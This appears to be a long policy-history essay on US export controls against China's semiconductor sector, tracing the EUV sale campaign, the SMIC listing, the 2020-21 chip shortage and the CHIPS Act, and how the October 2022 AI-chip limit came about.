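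The administration was left with diplomacy. Defense Department officials met their Dutch counterparts in late 2018 and in January 2019, and in June Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale. ASML's license expired unused on June 30. When Rutte visited the White House on July 18, a deputy national security adviser raised the sale with the Dutch delegation, and Rutte received an intelligence report on the possible consequences of China acquiring the technology. Shortly afterwards the Dutch government decided not to renew the license.

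Reuters relied on unnamed sources for most of this, and the Dutch foreign ministry said only that the Dutch government decides on such licenses. American pressure is still the most likely explanation, since the Dutch government had approved the sale a year earlier.

The US campaign to keep EUV machines out of China is the best evidence that the October 2022 equipment controls continued earlier policy. It seems to have mattered little which Chinese company was buying. In *Threats to U.S. National Security*, Nikakhtar (2022) told the Senate that Chinese companies could copy an EUV machine within three years of getting one. If officials believed that in 2019, they would have wanted to block even a single sale to any Chinese factory.

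It is less clear who deserves the credit. Ball (2025), who had worked on AI policy in Trump's second White House, says in *Export Control Loopholes* that Trump persuaded the Dutch, but Reuters could not establish whether Trump raised the sale with Rutte. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, credits Trump's deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger and the people around him. If Estevez is right, the policy depended more on staff than on the president and might have been easier to lose.

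The campaign also left a large gap, because ASML kept shipping its older machines to China and expected its Chinese sales to grow in 2020. Ball points out that China now makes all its advanced AI chips on ASML machines from the generation before EUV.

### Trump's objection in February 2020

After the audit, the Commerce Department considered lowering the 25 percent threshold in some cases. A lower threshold could have brought ASML's machines under American rules without Dutch consent. This is the clearest sign that the administration considered formal limits on foreign chipmaking equipment, though the administration never issued any.

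Trump publicly opposed further restrictions in February 2020. After the press reported that the government might stop General Electric from supplying engines for a new Chinese passenger jet, he said on February 18 that he would not sacrifice American companies to "a fake term of national security". According to Reuters' *Trump blasts proposed U.S. restrictions on sale of jet parts to China*, he also complained that officials were bringing him proposals that had nothing to do with national security, "including with chipmakers", and predicted that such rules would only move chip production to other countries. He tweeted that everyone in his administration was being told to make it easy to do business with the United States.

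Financial Advisor (2020) called this a rare public rebuke of the administration's China hardliners, who wanted to curb sales of goods "from semiconductors to jet engines". The American chip industry's trade group welcomed the rebuke and argued that sales of commercial products to China paid for research in the United States.

The timing may explain some of this, because Trump had just signed a trade deal that was supposed to bring in $200 billion of Chinese purchases. He also made an exception for Huawei, saying he had been very tough on it but did not have to be tough on everybody. The remarks therefore fit what his administration did next to Huawei better than they fit its treatment of SMIC. They are fairly strong evidence that in early 2020 Trump would have resisted a proposal to stop selling a profitable American chip to all of China. They are weaker evidence about the end of that year,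 by which time his administration had restricted SMIC twice.

### Military buyers as well as military uses

In April 2020 BIS tightened a rule on sales to the Chinese military. Since 2007, exporters had needed a license to send certain listed goods to China for military use. The new rule also required a license if the buyer was military, whatever it wanted the goods for, and Hull testified that BIS would deny these licenses by default. For example, if a Chinese air force unit ordered listed American electronics for its payroll office, the sale would need a license under the new rule but not under the old one. BIS also added goods to the list, according to the Federal Register.

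The definition of a military buyer was broad. Covington's *BIS Tightens Export Controls to Counter* (2020) explains that it included the armed forces, the national police, the intelligence services and anyone whose activities were meant to support military uses. A commercial company could therefore count as one. BIS warned exporters to examine their Chinese customers more closely because civilian and military work overlapped so much in China. In December it published a first list of military buyers, with 57 Chinese names, but exporters still had to check any customer not on it.

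At the same time, BIS ended an exception that let exporters send some goods on the control list to civilian buyers without a license. EY's *US Bureau of Industry and Security tightens export controls* (2020) describes both changes as aimed at the Chinese military and intelligence sectors, but ending the exception affected every Chinese customer for those goods, including those with no military ties. It was a small country-wide control, introduced two and a half years before the October 2022 rule. It did not affect AI chips such as the A100, which BIS had not put on the control list.

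### SMIC: letters, then a listing

A rule about military buyers is hard to apply to a chipmaker, which makes chips for many customers and may not know where they end up. In 2020, when suppliers applied for licenses to sell to SMIC under the military rule, the Commerce Department at first told them that they didn't need any, according to Fox Business' *U.S. tightens exports to China's chipmaker SMIC, citing risk of military use*. Within months, in a letter dated September 25, it told suppliers that they did. Bloomberg's *U.S. Imposes Restrictions on Exports to China’s Top Chipmaker* (2020) quotes BIS as finding "an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military end use".

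The letters required licenses only for certain products. Dawn's *US restricts exports to China's top chipmaker* named Lam Research, KLA and Applied Materials as American equipment makers that might need licenses. It also noted that the step was milder than putting SMIC on the Entity List, which the Pentagon had said earlier that month it was discussing with other departments. On November 12 Trump banned American investment in companies that the Pentagon had identified as Chinese military companies, and by early December SMIC was one of them (Thompson Hine, 2020).

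BIS put SMIC and ten related companies on the Entity List on December 18, 2020. It cited military-civil fusion and evidence of dealings between SMIC and "entities of concern" in China's military industry. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said in the Commerce Department's announcement that China must not use American technology, through SMIC, to develop its own advanced technology in support of its military. This went further than the reasons for listing Huawei or the supercomputing centers, because Ross wanted to limit what China could learn to make. BIS gave a similar reason for its equipment controls in 2022.

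The listing's terms were milder than the announcement. American suppliers needed a license for everything they sold to SMIC, but the Bureau of Industry and Security set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, including EUV technology. It would review applications for everything else case by case.

The word "uniquely" mattered because many chipmaking machines can work at several nodes. The Congressional Research Service calls such tools "node-agnostic" and dates specific controls on them to 2024. If a machine for depositing thin layers could serve both a 28 nm line and a 7 nm line, the 7 nm line did not uniquely require it, so the presumption apparently did not apply. SMIC was not yet mass-producing chips at 10 nm or below, so the listing targeted its possible future production and did little to the factories it was already running. Dorsey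 & Whitney (2021) noted that SMIC could keep importing American technology for nodes above 10 nm and might already own much of what it needed to go below that.

BIS could easily have been stricter with SMIC. The December notice covered 77 organizations and set a presumption of denial on all items for 60 of them, including several universities. BIS had treated the memory maker Fujian Jinhua the same way in 2018. In October 2021, a former senior Commerce official gave a likely reason for the difference, saying the aim had been to keep Huawei and SMIC from leading-edge technology without needlessly hurting other American exports (Freifeld and Alper, 2021, *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*).

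The 10 nm line also followed the old practice of staying a fixed distance ahead. Hull testified that 10 nm was then two generations behind the leading edge, and that a new generation arrives about every two years. But in October 2022, BIS extended its controls to Chinese production at 14 and 16 nm instead of moving the line to newer nodes as the industry advanced.

| | SMIC listing, December 2020 | Equipment controls, October 2022 |
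|---|---|---|
| Factories covered | SMIC and ten related companies | Any plant in China past the thresholds |
| Line for logic chips | 10 nm and below | 16 or 14 nm and below, with three-dimensional transistors |
| Goods BIS would normally refuse | Those uniquely required below the line | Any item under US export rules, if the plant was Chinese-owned |
| Americans servicing foreign machines | Not covered | License required |

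The December 2020 and October 2022 measures shared a purpose, but the later ones were much stronger. Merely keeping the SMIC listing up to date would not have led to the October 2022 equipment controls.

### What the licenses allowed

How strict a license requirement is depends on how officials decide the applications. Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* gives the figures for November 9, 2020 to April 20, 2021, which caused an outcry when a congressional committee released them in October 2021. BIS approved 113 of 169 applications to supply Huawei, worth $61.4 billion, and 188 of 206 to supply SMIC, worth $41.9 billion. It formally denied two applications for Huawei and one for SMIC, and returned most of the others without a decision.

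The dollar figures overstate what the two companies received. Licenses generally last four years, and the Commerce Department told Freifeld and Alper that exporters use only about half of them. By the Congressional Research Service's figures, direct American exports of chipmaking equipment to all of China came to $6.8 billion in 2021, less than a sixth of the value that BIS had licensed for SMIC alone in five months. Some of the licenses covered other goods, but the gap is too large for the license totals to be a guide to actual shipments.

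Most of the approvals were also for ordinary goods. 80 of the 113 licenses for Huawei and 121 of the 188 for SMIC covered items that needed a license only because the buyer was on the list. Companies are also unlikely to apply when they expect a refusal. Even so, the approval of more than nine in ten applications for SMIC shows that the listing mainly restricted the most advanced equipment. SMIC did not face the kind of sudden stop that had emptied Jinhua's factory of foreign engineers.

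Senator Marco Rubio said the approvals showed that Biden did not take the Chinese threat seriously, though Trump was still president for a little under half of the period. The Commerce Department said it was applying policies that the Trump administration had written and Biden had kept. BIS had also approved $87 billion of licenses for Huawei under Trump. In the Trump administration's last week, McGregor (2021), in *Tech stocks slump on report of Trump’s parting shot at Huawei*, relayed a report that officials were revoking or rejecting some of the licenses of Huawei's suppliers, so the policy was still changing when Biden took over.

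Nikakhtar blamed the review standards for the number of approvals, which she said had surprised Congress. In her view, it made no sense to put a company on the Entity List for harmful activities and then judge applications to export to it as leniently as those for any other company. In August 2020, BIS had eased the standard for most exports to Huawei too.

Licensing figures suggest that BIS had not become much stricter overall. According to Nikakhtar (2023), in *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I*, BIS denied 0.9 percent of all applications worldwide in 2017 and 1.2 percent in 2020, and approved well over 90 percent of applications for China. Formal denials understate refusals, however, because officials returned another 12 to 15 percent of applications each year without action, sometimes, she said, to avoid a dispute between departments. BIS was also less generous to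 listed Chinese organizations over a longer period than in the five-month snapshot. Export Compliance Daily reports that from 2018 to 2023 BIS approved $335 billion of license applications involving them, and denied, revoked or returned $545 billion.

### Was there a plan for AI chips?

The Trump administration issued no China-wide limit on AI chips, and ordinary Chinese companies could buy the A100 without a license.

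It is harder to rule out that someone proposed a control on AI chips. The Congressional Research Service's overview of the first Trump administration's chip controls mentions no such proposal. In Hull's review of how export controls had responded to China's military modernization, the first control on AI chips is the October 2022 rule. But both describe what the government did, so they might omit an idea that officials discussed and dropped. Trump's complaint about proposals involving chipmakers shows that some ideas never became policy, but he did not say which chips or buyers the proposals concerned.

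Hull gave several reasons why AI was hard to control. After the 2018 notice on emerging technologies, many companies and experts told BIS that AI wasn't even an emerging technology. Officials could not easily separate a phone's voice assistant from similar software that might launch munitions on a spoken command. They also heard that the United States did not lead in many parts of the field, so controls would only hurt American companies.

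Restricting the hardware avoids most of these problems. BIS could measure a chip's speed without deciding what AI was, and American companies clearly led the market. In April 2023 Hull, the former head of BIS, still struggled to say how far controls on AI should reach. The easiest approach he could offer was to restrict particular uses and users, "similar to the October 2022 semiconductor controls", and to add thresholds for particular countries. If BIS had prepared a plan for AI chips in 2019 or 2020, Hull would probably not have needed the Biden administration's rule as a model.

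Nikakhtar described a similar impasse in May 2022, using AI as her example. She said the government was still debating whether to control broad categories of emerging technology immediately or wait until it could define the technologies precisely. This is indirect evidence, but it suggests that no plan for a country-wide limit on AI chips was ready when Trump left office.

### The same path?

In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, Estevez said that the first Trump administration "was on that same path", and described the controls on China as "a continuity of action" between the two presidents. His examples were the end of EUV sales and the Huawei controls. He ran BIS when it issued the October rule and gave the interview after Trump had begun to loosen the controls, so he had some advantage in presenting them as partly Trump's own. The EUV example is still a good one, because both administrations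 wanted to keep China from making the most advanced chips and were willing to press allies to help.

The Congressional Research Service describes the first Trump administration's approach as mostly "actor-based", but that refers to its method, so Estevez could still be right about its aim. The word "mostly" also leaves room for the EUV campaign and the abolished exception for civilian buyers.

The method matters because listing more companies does not create a country-wide control. Nikakhtar made this point five months before the October rule, when she told the Senate that company listings and controls on particular products "are not substitutes". BIS could have listed another hundred Chinese companies without affecting an unlisted university that wanted A100s. Nikakhtar was arguing for more product controls, so at least one former Trump official wanted to go beyond the company listings of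 those years.

Hull treats the Huawei, SMIC and October 2022 measures as parts of one "profound shift" over about a decade. But he says the October rule applied Sullivan's view that a relative advantage was no longer enough. The SMIC listing, which set its limit two generations behind the leading edge, still relied on a relative advantage.

Estevez's reason for the chip controls also differed from BIS's reasons for listing SMIC. He told The Wire China that AI would drive future military operations and that the United States had to keep its advantage there. BIS's reasons concern the Chinese military in general and do not mention AI. An official who wanted to stop SMIC from making advanced chips for the Chinese army did not need to worry about the chips Nvidia was selling to Chinese internet companies.

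The break with Trump's policy also came later than the change of president. BIS was still using Trump-era standards for some well-known Chinese companies in early 2022, according to the South China Morning Post's *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms early 2022*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee valued the licenses approved for listed Chinese companies in that later data at more than $23 billion, with only eight percent of applications denied. For at least its first year, the Biden administration largely continued the policy it had inherited, which gives some idea of what would have happened if that policy had stayed in place. EUV machines would have stayed out of China and SMIC on the Entity List, while most older equipment and nearly all AI chips would have kept arriving.

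The US government had acted against Jinhua in 2018, EUV sales in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, so some further tightening on Chinese chip factories was likely under almost any president. A baseline that assumes no new equipment controls is therefore probably too static. There had been no comparable series of measures on AI chips.

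## Did the chip shortage of 2020–21 push the government toward controls?

Carmakers began to run out of chips around the time BIS listed SMIC in December 2020. The shortage closed assembly lines and made chip supply a problem for the White House, where officials were also planning the October 2022 controls. The shortage contributed a lot to the subsidies that Congress passed in August 2022, but there is little evidence connecting it to the controls. It probably had little effect on them, and least of all on the limit on AI chips.

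### Why chips ran short

Carmakers canceled many chip orders in the spring of 2020 because they expected the pandemic to depress sales for a long time. People stuck at home were buying computers and other electronics, so chip factories gave the capacity to the companies that made those products. When car sales recovered sooner than expected, the factories were already full.

A chip factory already running near capacity can't catch up quickly. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021), the American industry's trade group, told BIS that processing a wafer takes hundreds of steps over one to two months, followed by packaging and testing. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022), factories had been running at more than 90 percent of capacity since the second quarter of 2020, which is very high for machines that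 need regular maintenance. Fires, winter storms, energy shortages and pandemic closures then stopped some factories. Even before 2020, manufacturers had found it hard to buy equipment for making older kinds of chips.

American export controls probably made the chip shortage somewhat worse. Huawei had strong reason to stockpile before TSMC's deliveries ended in September 2020. Other Chinese companies had reason to stockpile in case they were restricted next, and SMIC's customers had reason to look for capacity elsewhere once Washington restricted SMIC. The Commerce Department's list of causes includes none of this, and the effect is hard to separate from that of the surge in demand during the pandemic. But to the extent that there was an effect, it was the controls contributing to the shortage, not the shortage pushing the government toward controls.

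Automakers built nearly 8 million fewer cars in 2021 than expected, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, and some analysts put the lost revenue at more than $210 billion. CSIS's *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain* cites a Commerce Department estimate that the shortage cut U.S. GDP by $240 billion, or about 1 percent, that year.

The best-known figure comes from the department's survey of more than 150 companies, published in January 2022. The median buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 days in 2021. This applied only to the chips that the responding buyers found hardest to get. The summary in the U.S. Department of Commerce's press release, *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need*, omits that qualification. The figure was still alarming, because if an outbreak closed a chip plant in Asia for two or three weeks, an American factory with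 five days' stock could be idle for most of that time.

### Which chips were scarce

The companies surveyed were mainly short of microcontrollers, the simple processors that run things like car windows and medical devices, along with analog chips for managing power and radio signals, and optoelectronic chips for sensors. The U.S. Department of Commerce listed examples of the nodes affected, and none was newer than 40 nm.

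| Chips | Node |
|---|---|
| Scarce microcontrollers | 40 to 250 nm |
| Scarce analog chips | 40 to 800 nm |
| Scarce optoelectronic chips | 65 to 180 nm |
| Logic chips made at plants under the October 2022 equipment controls | 16 or 14 nm and newer |
| Nvidia's A100 | 7 nm |

The shortage and the October rule therefore concerned almost entirely different products. A carmaker short of 90 nm microcontrollers would gain nothing, and lose nothing directly, if Nvidia stopped selling A100s in China, so any connection between the shortage and the controls has to be political.

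### The supply chain order and the June 2021 review

On February 24, 2021, five weeks after taking office, President Biden ordered a 100-day review of the supply of chips, large batteries, critical minerals and medicines (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2021). The Commerce Department coordinated the chip part, and BIS, which later wrote the October 2022 rule, collected the public comments. BIS thus spent part of that spring studying where chips and chipmaking machines came from.

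The reviewers published their findings on June 8 and mostly wanted to increase supply. They asked Congress for at least $50 billion for American chip manufacturing and research. The administration also set up a task force on shortages and promised to help producers and buyers share information.

The Biden administration's 100-day supply chain report also recommended export controls, which is the most direct link between the supply problem and the controls in any official document. King & Spalding's *Biden Administration Issues 100-Day Supply Chain Report* (2021) quotes the recommendation that the government "should target and implement export controls on critical semiconductor equipment and technologies" to address certain weaknesses in the supply chain. The administration wanted to limit advanced chipmaking in "countries of concern" while keeping the American industry in the lead.

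A ban on exporting chipmaking machines to China would not obviously relieve a shortage, since fewer machines there would mean fewer chips in the world. The reviewers' argument makes more sense as a long-term one, since they also accused China of using aggressive and often unfair measures to capture market share in critical industries. If subsidized Chinese plants drove other producers out of business, the United States might one day depend on them. BIS had used much the same reasoning against Fujian Jinhua in 2018. In her statement on the review, carried in I-Connect007's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Statement on Biden-Harris Administration 100-Day Supply Chain Review*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described "two related crises", a short-term shortage and a long-term challenge to American leadership in chips. The recommended controls addressed the long-term challenge.

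The reviewers did not say which controls they wanted. Baker McKenzie's *Biden Administration Supply Chain Reports Deeper Dive 3* (2021), a law firm's analysis, found no specific proposal but inferred some likely targets from the strengths they attributed to American companies:

- chip design software and reusable circuit designs;
- machines for etching, doping, depositing and polishing the layers of a chip;
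- equipment for testing finished chips.

The October rule did restrict some deposition machines, but AI chips were not among the likely targets, even though the United States led in those too. The reviewers also wanted to work with allies on controls, whereas BIS issued the October rule alone.

The review probably didn't start the work on equipment controls either. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that the officials who later planned the controls were told as early as the transition, before Biden took office and ordered the review, to begin on chipmaking equipment. The review's recommendation looks more like a public sign of what the White House already intended. The shortage was beginning to hurt carmakers during the transition, so the dates alone do not rule out that it influenced those instructions. But these officials had been developing their ideas at CSET and the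 National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), where the concern was the technological rivalry with China.

### From the 2020 subsidy bills to the CHIPS and Science Act

The campaign for subsidies also began before the shortage became serious. In June 2020, members of both parties introduced bills to pay companies to build chip factories in the United States. Congress included a version in the annual defense act that became law on January 1, 2021, but provided no money for it. In June 2021 the program was still languishing in Congress, according to CSIS's *Experts React*.

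The shortage gave supporters of federal chip funding a much better argument. Communications Daily's *'Take the Lead' on Chip Shortage* noted that the White House published its review on the day the Senate was due to pass a bill containing the money. The Commerce Department also used its January 2022 survey to press Congress for the $52 billion Biden had proposed.

Passing the bill took another half a year. The White House helped combine the subsidies with a bill on basic research, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), a research institute that interviewed 33 former Biden officials about China policy. The combined bill needed 60 votes in the Senate. Presenting it as a way to compete with China helped win over some Republicans, and several, including their leader Mitch McConnell, decided to support it after a last-minute briefing. Biden signed the CHIPS and Science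 Act on August 9, 2022, with $52.7 billion for chips.

The shortage was therefore only one of the arguments for the Act, and the Act's funding didn't closely match it. Congress reserved just $2 billion of the $39 billion in factory funding for plants that make older types of chips. Kei Koizumi, a White House science official who worked on the Act, later told The Wire China that the motive was a "national security imperative" to keep some chip manufacturing, especially of leading-edge chips, in the United States.

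The Act also required companies that took a subsidy to agree not to significantly expand chip manufacturing in China for ten years. If a company broke that agreement, the Commerce Department could reclaim the money. Congress made exceptions for older chips, which for logic meant 28 nm and older. Companies could keep running existing plants that made these chips, and could build new capacity for them if it mainly served the Chinese market.

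These limits came two months before the October rule and shared some of its purpose. They reached multinationals such as TSMC and Samsung, whose plants in China BIS would treat more leniently than Chinese-owned ones. They are good evidence that, whatever BIS was planning, Congress wanted to slow the growth of advanced chipmaking in China in the summer of 2022. But they applied only to companies that accepted the subsidy, and they did not affect the sale of AI chips.

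### A problem for the president

The shortage could have made the controls more likely by making presidents care about chips. Biden's staff met with carmakers and chipmakers, and the government set up a system to warn of pandemic closures at chip plants around the world. After a year of this work, an official proposing chip controls would not have had to explain to the president why chips mattered.

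The government was already paying attention to chips before the shortage. Obama and Trump had both blocked Chinese purchases of chip companies, and Trump's government had lobbied the Dutch prime minister to stop the sale of a chipmaking machine to China. The shortage made chips a familiar subject to voters and to members of Congress with car plants in their districts, but the Commerce Department wrote the October 2022 rule.

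The shortage also drew attention to Taiwan. The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS in April 2021 that Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for making logic chips below 10 nm, with South Korea holding the rest. The White House reviewers used the same percentage for leading-edge chips. Such heavy dependence on an island that China claims gave the United States a strong reason to build factories at home, but a weaker reason to stop selling chips to China.

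The same concentration of production gave Washington a way to cut China off from advanced chips. But the NSCAI staff had noticed this around the time of the 2020 Huawei rules, so they did not need the shortage to see it.

### Did the subsidies make the controls easier to defend?

An administration that has just given an industry $52.7 billion can more easily ask it to give up some customers. The dates fit this idea, since BIS sent its letter to Nvidia on August 26, 2022, 17 days after Biden signed the CHIPS Act.

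At least one senior official, BIS head Alan Estevez, saw the two policies as a pair. He described the strategy as impeding China while running faster at home, and called the Act "the oil and machinery to make us run faster", as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Steinfeld (2025), in a law journal, likewise describes chip restrictions and domestic manufacturing as priorities the administration pursued at the same time. Neither gives the shortage as the reason for the restrictions. Estevez's remark is about competition with China, and officials could have held that view without a chip shortage.

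The subsidies also largely missed the companies that the AI chip limit would hurt. Nvidia, which stood to lose the most, has no factories to subsidize. The argument is stronger for American equipment makers, which could expect to sell machines to the new plants in Arizona or Ohio while losing sales in China. But the three largest still lobbied hard against the restrictions after October.

A stronger objection is that, according to The Wire China, Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, when it was still uncertain whether Congress would fund the subsidies. So the decision in principle did not depend on the Act. The Act could still have affected the release date, since the White House had a reason not to anger chip companies while it needed their help to pass the bill. But former officials attribute the timing to China's military exercises after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House,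 visited Taiwan on August 2. The visit and the signing were only a week apart, so we can't tell from the dates which mattered more, and the officials' recollections are the better evidence.

### Reasons to wait

The shortage could also have made the government more reluctant to impose controls. China makes many of the world's older chips, and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that China and Taiwan together had more than 60 percent of the world's capacity for assembling, packaging and testing chips. If Beijing had responded to American controls by delaying shipments, it could have disrupted American factories that had only a few days' stock. In April 2021 the association, which represented almost the entire US chip industry, asked for targeted controls that would "avoid broad unilateral restrictions". Its members wanted to keep their Chinese customers, so they would probably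 have made the same request without a shortage.

Estevez told The Wire China that before each major control, officials worked through a checklist that included the impact on industry and the likely retaliation. Companies in the Commerce Department's survey, whose answers were due in November 2021, did not expect the shortage to end within six months. The timing of the October 2022 controls would therefore be consistent with the government waiting for the worst of the shortage to pass.

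In the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's account, though, an internal debate over how far to go and whether the controls would work delayed them, and chip companies warned of lost profits. The account doesn't mention scarcity among the objections. But it is a history of China policy based largely on interviews, so it could have missed a worry about microcontrollers that someone at the Commerce Department raised and others quickly answered.

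According to the same account, carmakers generally supported the controls more than chipmakers did because they had less at stake in China. Carmakers had suffered most from the shortage, so they would have been the most likely to object if they had feared another one. This evidence is not very solid, because the account describes the equipment makers that later lobbied against the restrictions in the same way.

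For AI chips, scarcity was, if anything, a reason to go ahead with controls. Demand for advanced chips was growing everywhere and factory capacity was limited, so Nvidia had a good chance of selling elsewhere the chips it could no longer sell in China. Something similar had already happened at TSMC in 2020, when other customers took over Huawei's capacity within months.

### What the rule would have looked like without the shortage

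The shortage might have influenced the equipment controls by giving officials a reason to spare China's older factories. BIS set its line for logic chips well away from the nodes where chips were scarce. But the SMIC listing had already left most older production alone before Washington began to treat the shortage as a crisis. A rule meant to keep advanced chips from China's military would have had much the same line without the shortage.

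There is even less sign of an effect on the AI chip limit. Estevez's stated reason was military AI, not the supply of chips. Former officials have some reason to prefer a strategic explanation to an economic one, especially for a rule they had to defend on national security grounds. Still, the rule supports their explanation, because an official trying to secure car chips would have had no use for a threshold just below the A100.

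Without the shortage, the United States would probably still have restricted AI chips in the same way and within a few months of the same date. But Congress had left the CHIPS and Science Act's program unfunded before the shortage, and it might otherwise have provided less money or provided it later. The government would then have had less to offer the companies that lost sales because of the equipment controls, and those companies might have won more exceptions.

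## How did the Biden administration come to restrict AI chips?

The limit on AI chips grew out of a plan to restrict chipmaking equipment. During 2021 a small group of White House officials decided that China should lose access to AI chips as well. Most of them came from a research center that had advised against a broad chip ban in papers published a year earlier. They needed more than a year to persuade the rest of the government.

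Most of the evidence comes from three accounts that rely heavily on former officials. WIRED interviewed more than ten former officials and experts, The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace interviewed 33 former Biden officials. The accounts overlap, since Carnegie cites The Wire China on several points. Carnegie also thanks some of the rule's main designers for their help. People who wanted strict controls therefore provide most of the testimony. In Carnegie's account, the case against strict controls comes mainly from one former Treasury official.

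### What the researchers had proposed

Four of the White House officials had worked at CSET. Jason Matheny was its founding director, and Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan studied technology and national security there. Chris McGuire came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), where Matheny had been a member. CSET and the NSCAI published proposals before Biden's staff had settled on any policy, so their papers show what people in these groups wanted before they had power.

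In February 2020, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn 2020) assessed what a government could restrict to hold back a rival's AI. Flynn argued that controls on general-purpose AI software would mainly hurt American research, because most of it was already free online. Chipmaking equipment was the best target, because only a few firms in allied countries could make it and a machine costing more than $100 million is hard to smuggle. AI chips were "not yet a promising target", because if the United States stopped selling them while China could still buy the equipment, China would learn to make its own chips, as it had in Flynn's example of the TaihuLight supercomputer.

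Chhabra co-wrote a second CSET paper that month with four others. *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020) proposed ten projects for the United States and its allies, one of which was to restrict equipment so that China would keep depending on imported AI chips. If they did this, the paper said, the United States, Taiwan and South Korea should then agree on the terms for exporting leading-edge AI chips to China. Those terms could have been strict, but the proposal assumed that exports would continue.

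The clearest statement came in April, when Khan and Flynn (2020) argued in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands should stop licensing exports to China of lithography machines that can make chips at 45 nm or below. They estimated that export controls on equipment could cut China's share of world chip capacity, adjusted for quality, from 3 percent to 0.2 percent. But they wanted democracies to keep selling China chips for peaceful commercial purposes and refuse only its military and surveillance agencies. Continued sales would leave Chinese chipmakers with fewer customers at home.

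Khan and Flynn wanted much broader controls on chipmaking equipment than the October 2022 rule imposed, but much narrower controls on chips. Their equipment controls would have covered factories about three generations older than those at BIS's threshold of 16 or 14 nm, while a Chinese internet company could have kept buying A100s.

CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* also aimed to keep China dependent on imports of advanced chips. The NSCAI, quoted in WIRED, called for coordinating controls on advanced chipmaking equipment with allies. Buchanan came closest to the later policy. Buchanan (2019) had discussed with senators whether export controls suited AI at all. Buchanan (2020), in *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy*, described AI as the product of computing power, algorithms and data. According to WIRED, Buchanan warned in August 2020 that the United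 States was probably running out of time to restrain China's access to computing power. Restraining access could mean refusing to sell chips to China as well as preventing China from making them.

CSET was one of several groups interested in equipment controls. CSIS's *AI Export Controls for National Security* named equipment as perhaps the best opportunity to slow competitors' AI. By the autumn of 2020, Layton (2020), in *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security*, sorted the debate over equipment exports into three camps, ranging from those who wanted no restrictions to those who wanted to separate US and Chinese technology altogether. An official who proposed equipment controls in January 2021 was therefore joining an existing debate in Washington. Proposing to refuse AI chips to every buyer in China, however, went beyond what even Khan, Flynn and Chhabra had published.

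### From dependence to denial

According to WIRED, the early work on equipment rested on the theory that without the machines, China would have no Nvidia of its own and its AI developers would have to keep buying from American suppliers. As the Biden team assembled in 2021, some officials concluded that restricting equipment was no longer enough, because Chinese developers could still buy the best chips. They began to seek support for cutting off the chips too.

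If the United States keeps China dependent, it can threaten to stop sales later, perhaps in a crisis or a negotiation. Stopping sales now has an immediate effect but gives up most of that threat.

The change can be seen as the next step in Flynn's plan, since Flynn had written that AI chips were not *yet* a good target. Once China cannot buy chipmaking machines, a chip ban is less likely to lead to Chinese substitutes. The Carnegie Endowment reports that research by CSET and the NSCAI supported this reasoning by showing how hard it would be for China to build the machines itself. But in October 2022 Japan and the Netherlands had not yet agreed to restrict their own machines, so Flynn's condition was only partly met. Officials acted sooner than the paper advised, which suggests they had come to see waiting as more dangerous.

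Buchanan attributes this sense of urgency to new evidence about computing power. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, he points to a 2020 paper on scaling laws and to GPT-3, released that May. According to scaling laws, an AI model's error falls by roughly a constant fraction each time its developer multiplies the computing power by a given factor. If that continued, whoever had the most chips could build the best models without any new scientific idea.

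The dates partly support Buchanan. Flynn, Khan and Chhabra's papers on selling chips to China came out before GPT-3, and Buchanan's warning about access to computing power came after it. But the NSCAI's final report came out in March 2021, ten months after GPT-3, and still emphasized equipment. Some of the officials may also have held stronger views than their institutions published, since Buchanan says he always wanted to be very aggressive.

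The new focus on computing power also undermined the old practice of keeping China two generations behind. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials worried that a buyer could combine many older chips to match newer ones. If each generation were three times as fast as the last, nine chips from two generations back could do roughly the work of one new chip. The older chips would cost more in total and use more electricity, but officials expected China to get around those limits. This helps explain why BIS set its threshold just under the A100, which had been on sale since 2020, rather than restricting only the newest chips.

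### When did they decide?

Sullivan recalls in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* that he set up a directorate for technology and national security within the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy. Chhabra ran the directorate.

| When | What happened | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Transition, late 2020 to January 2021 | Incoming officials start work on equipment controls | The Wire China, WIRED |
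| By summer 2021 | Cabinet-level officials approve the directorate's strategy paper | Carnegie Endowment |
| Late 2021 | A first plan for the controls is ready | Carnegie Endowment |
| By early 2022 | Biden signs off on the controls | The Wire China |
| Spring 2022 | Alan Estevez takes over BIS and soon hears of the plan from Chhabra and Matheny | WIRED |
| August 26, 2022 | The government tells Nvidia that it needs licenses | Carnegie Endowment |
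| October 7, 2022 | BIS releases the rule | All three |

The accounts differ most on when the decision became final. The Carnegie Endowment describes high-level deliberation from late 2021 until the rule came out, but doesn't say when Biden decided. WIRED places the revolution in American strategy in the six months after Estevez joined BIS, but if The Wire China is right, Biden had already approved the controls by then. Buchanan told ChinaTalk only that the group got to the point of acting "eventually in 2022".

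These versions are compatible if Biden approved the controls in principle early in the year and the departments then argued about details. This fits Estevez's recollection that the White House wanted to restrict more items while the Commerce Department wanted a more tailored rule. If this is the right order, later events such as Pelosi's visit to Taiwan could have changed the date or details of the controls but did not cause the decision.

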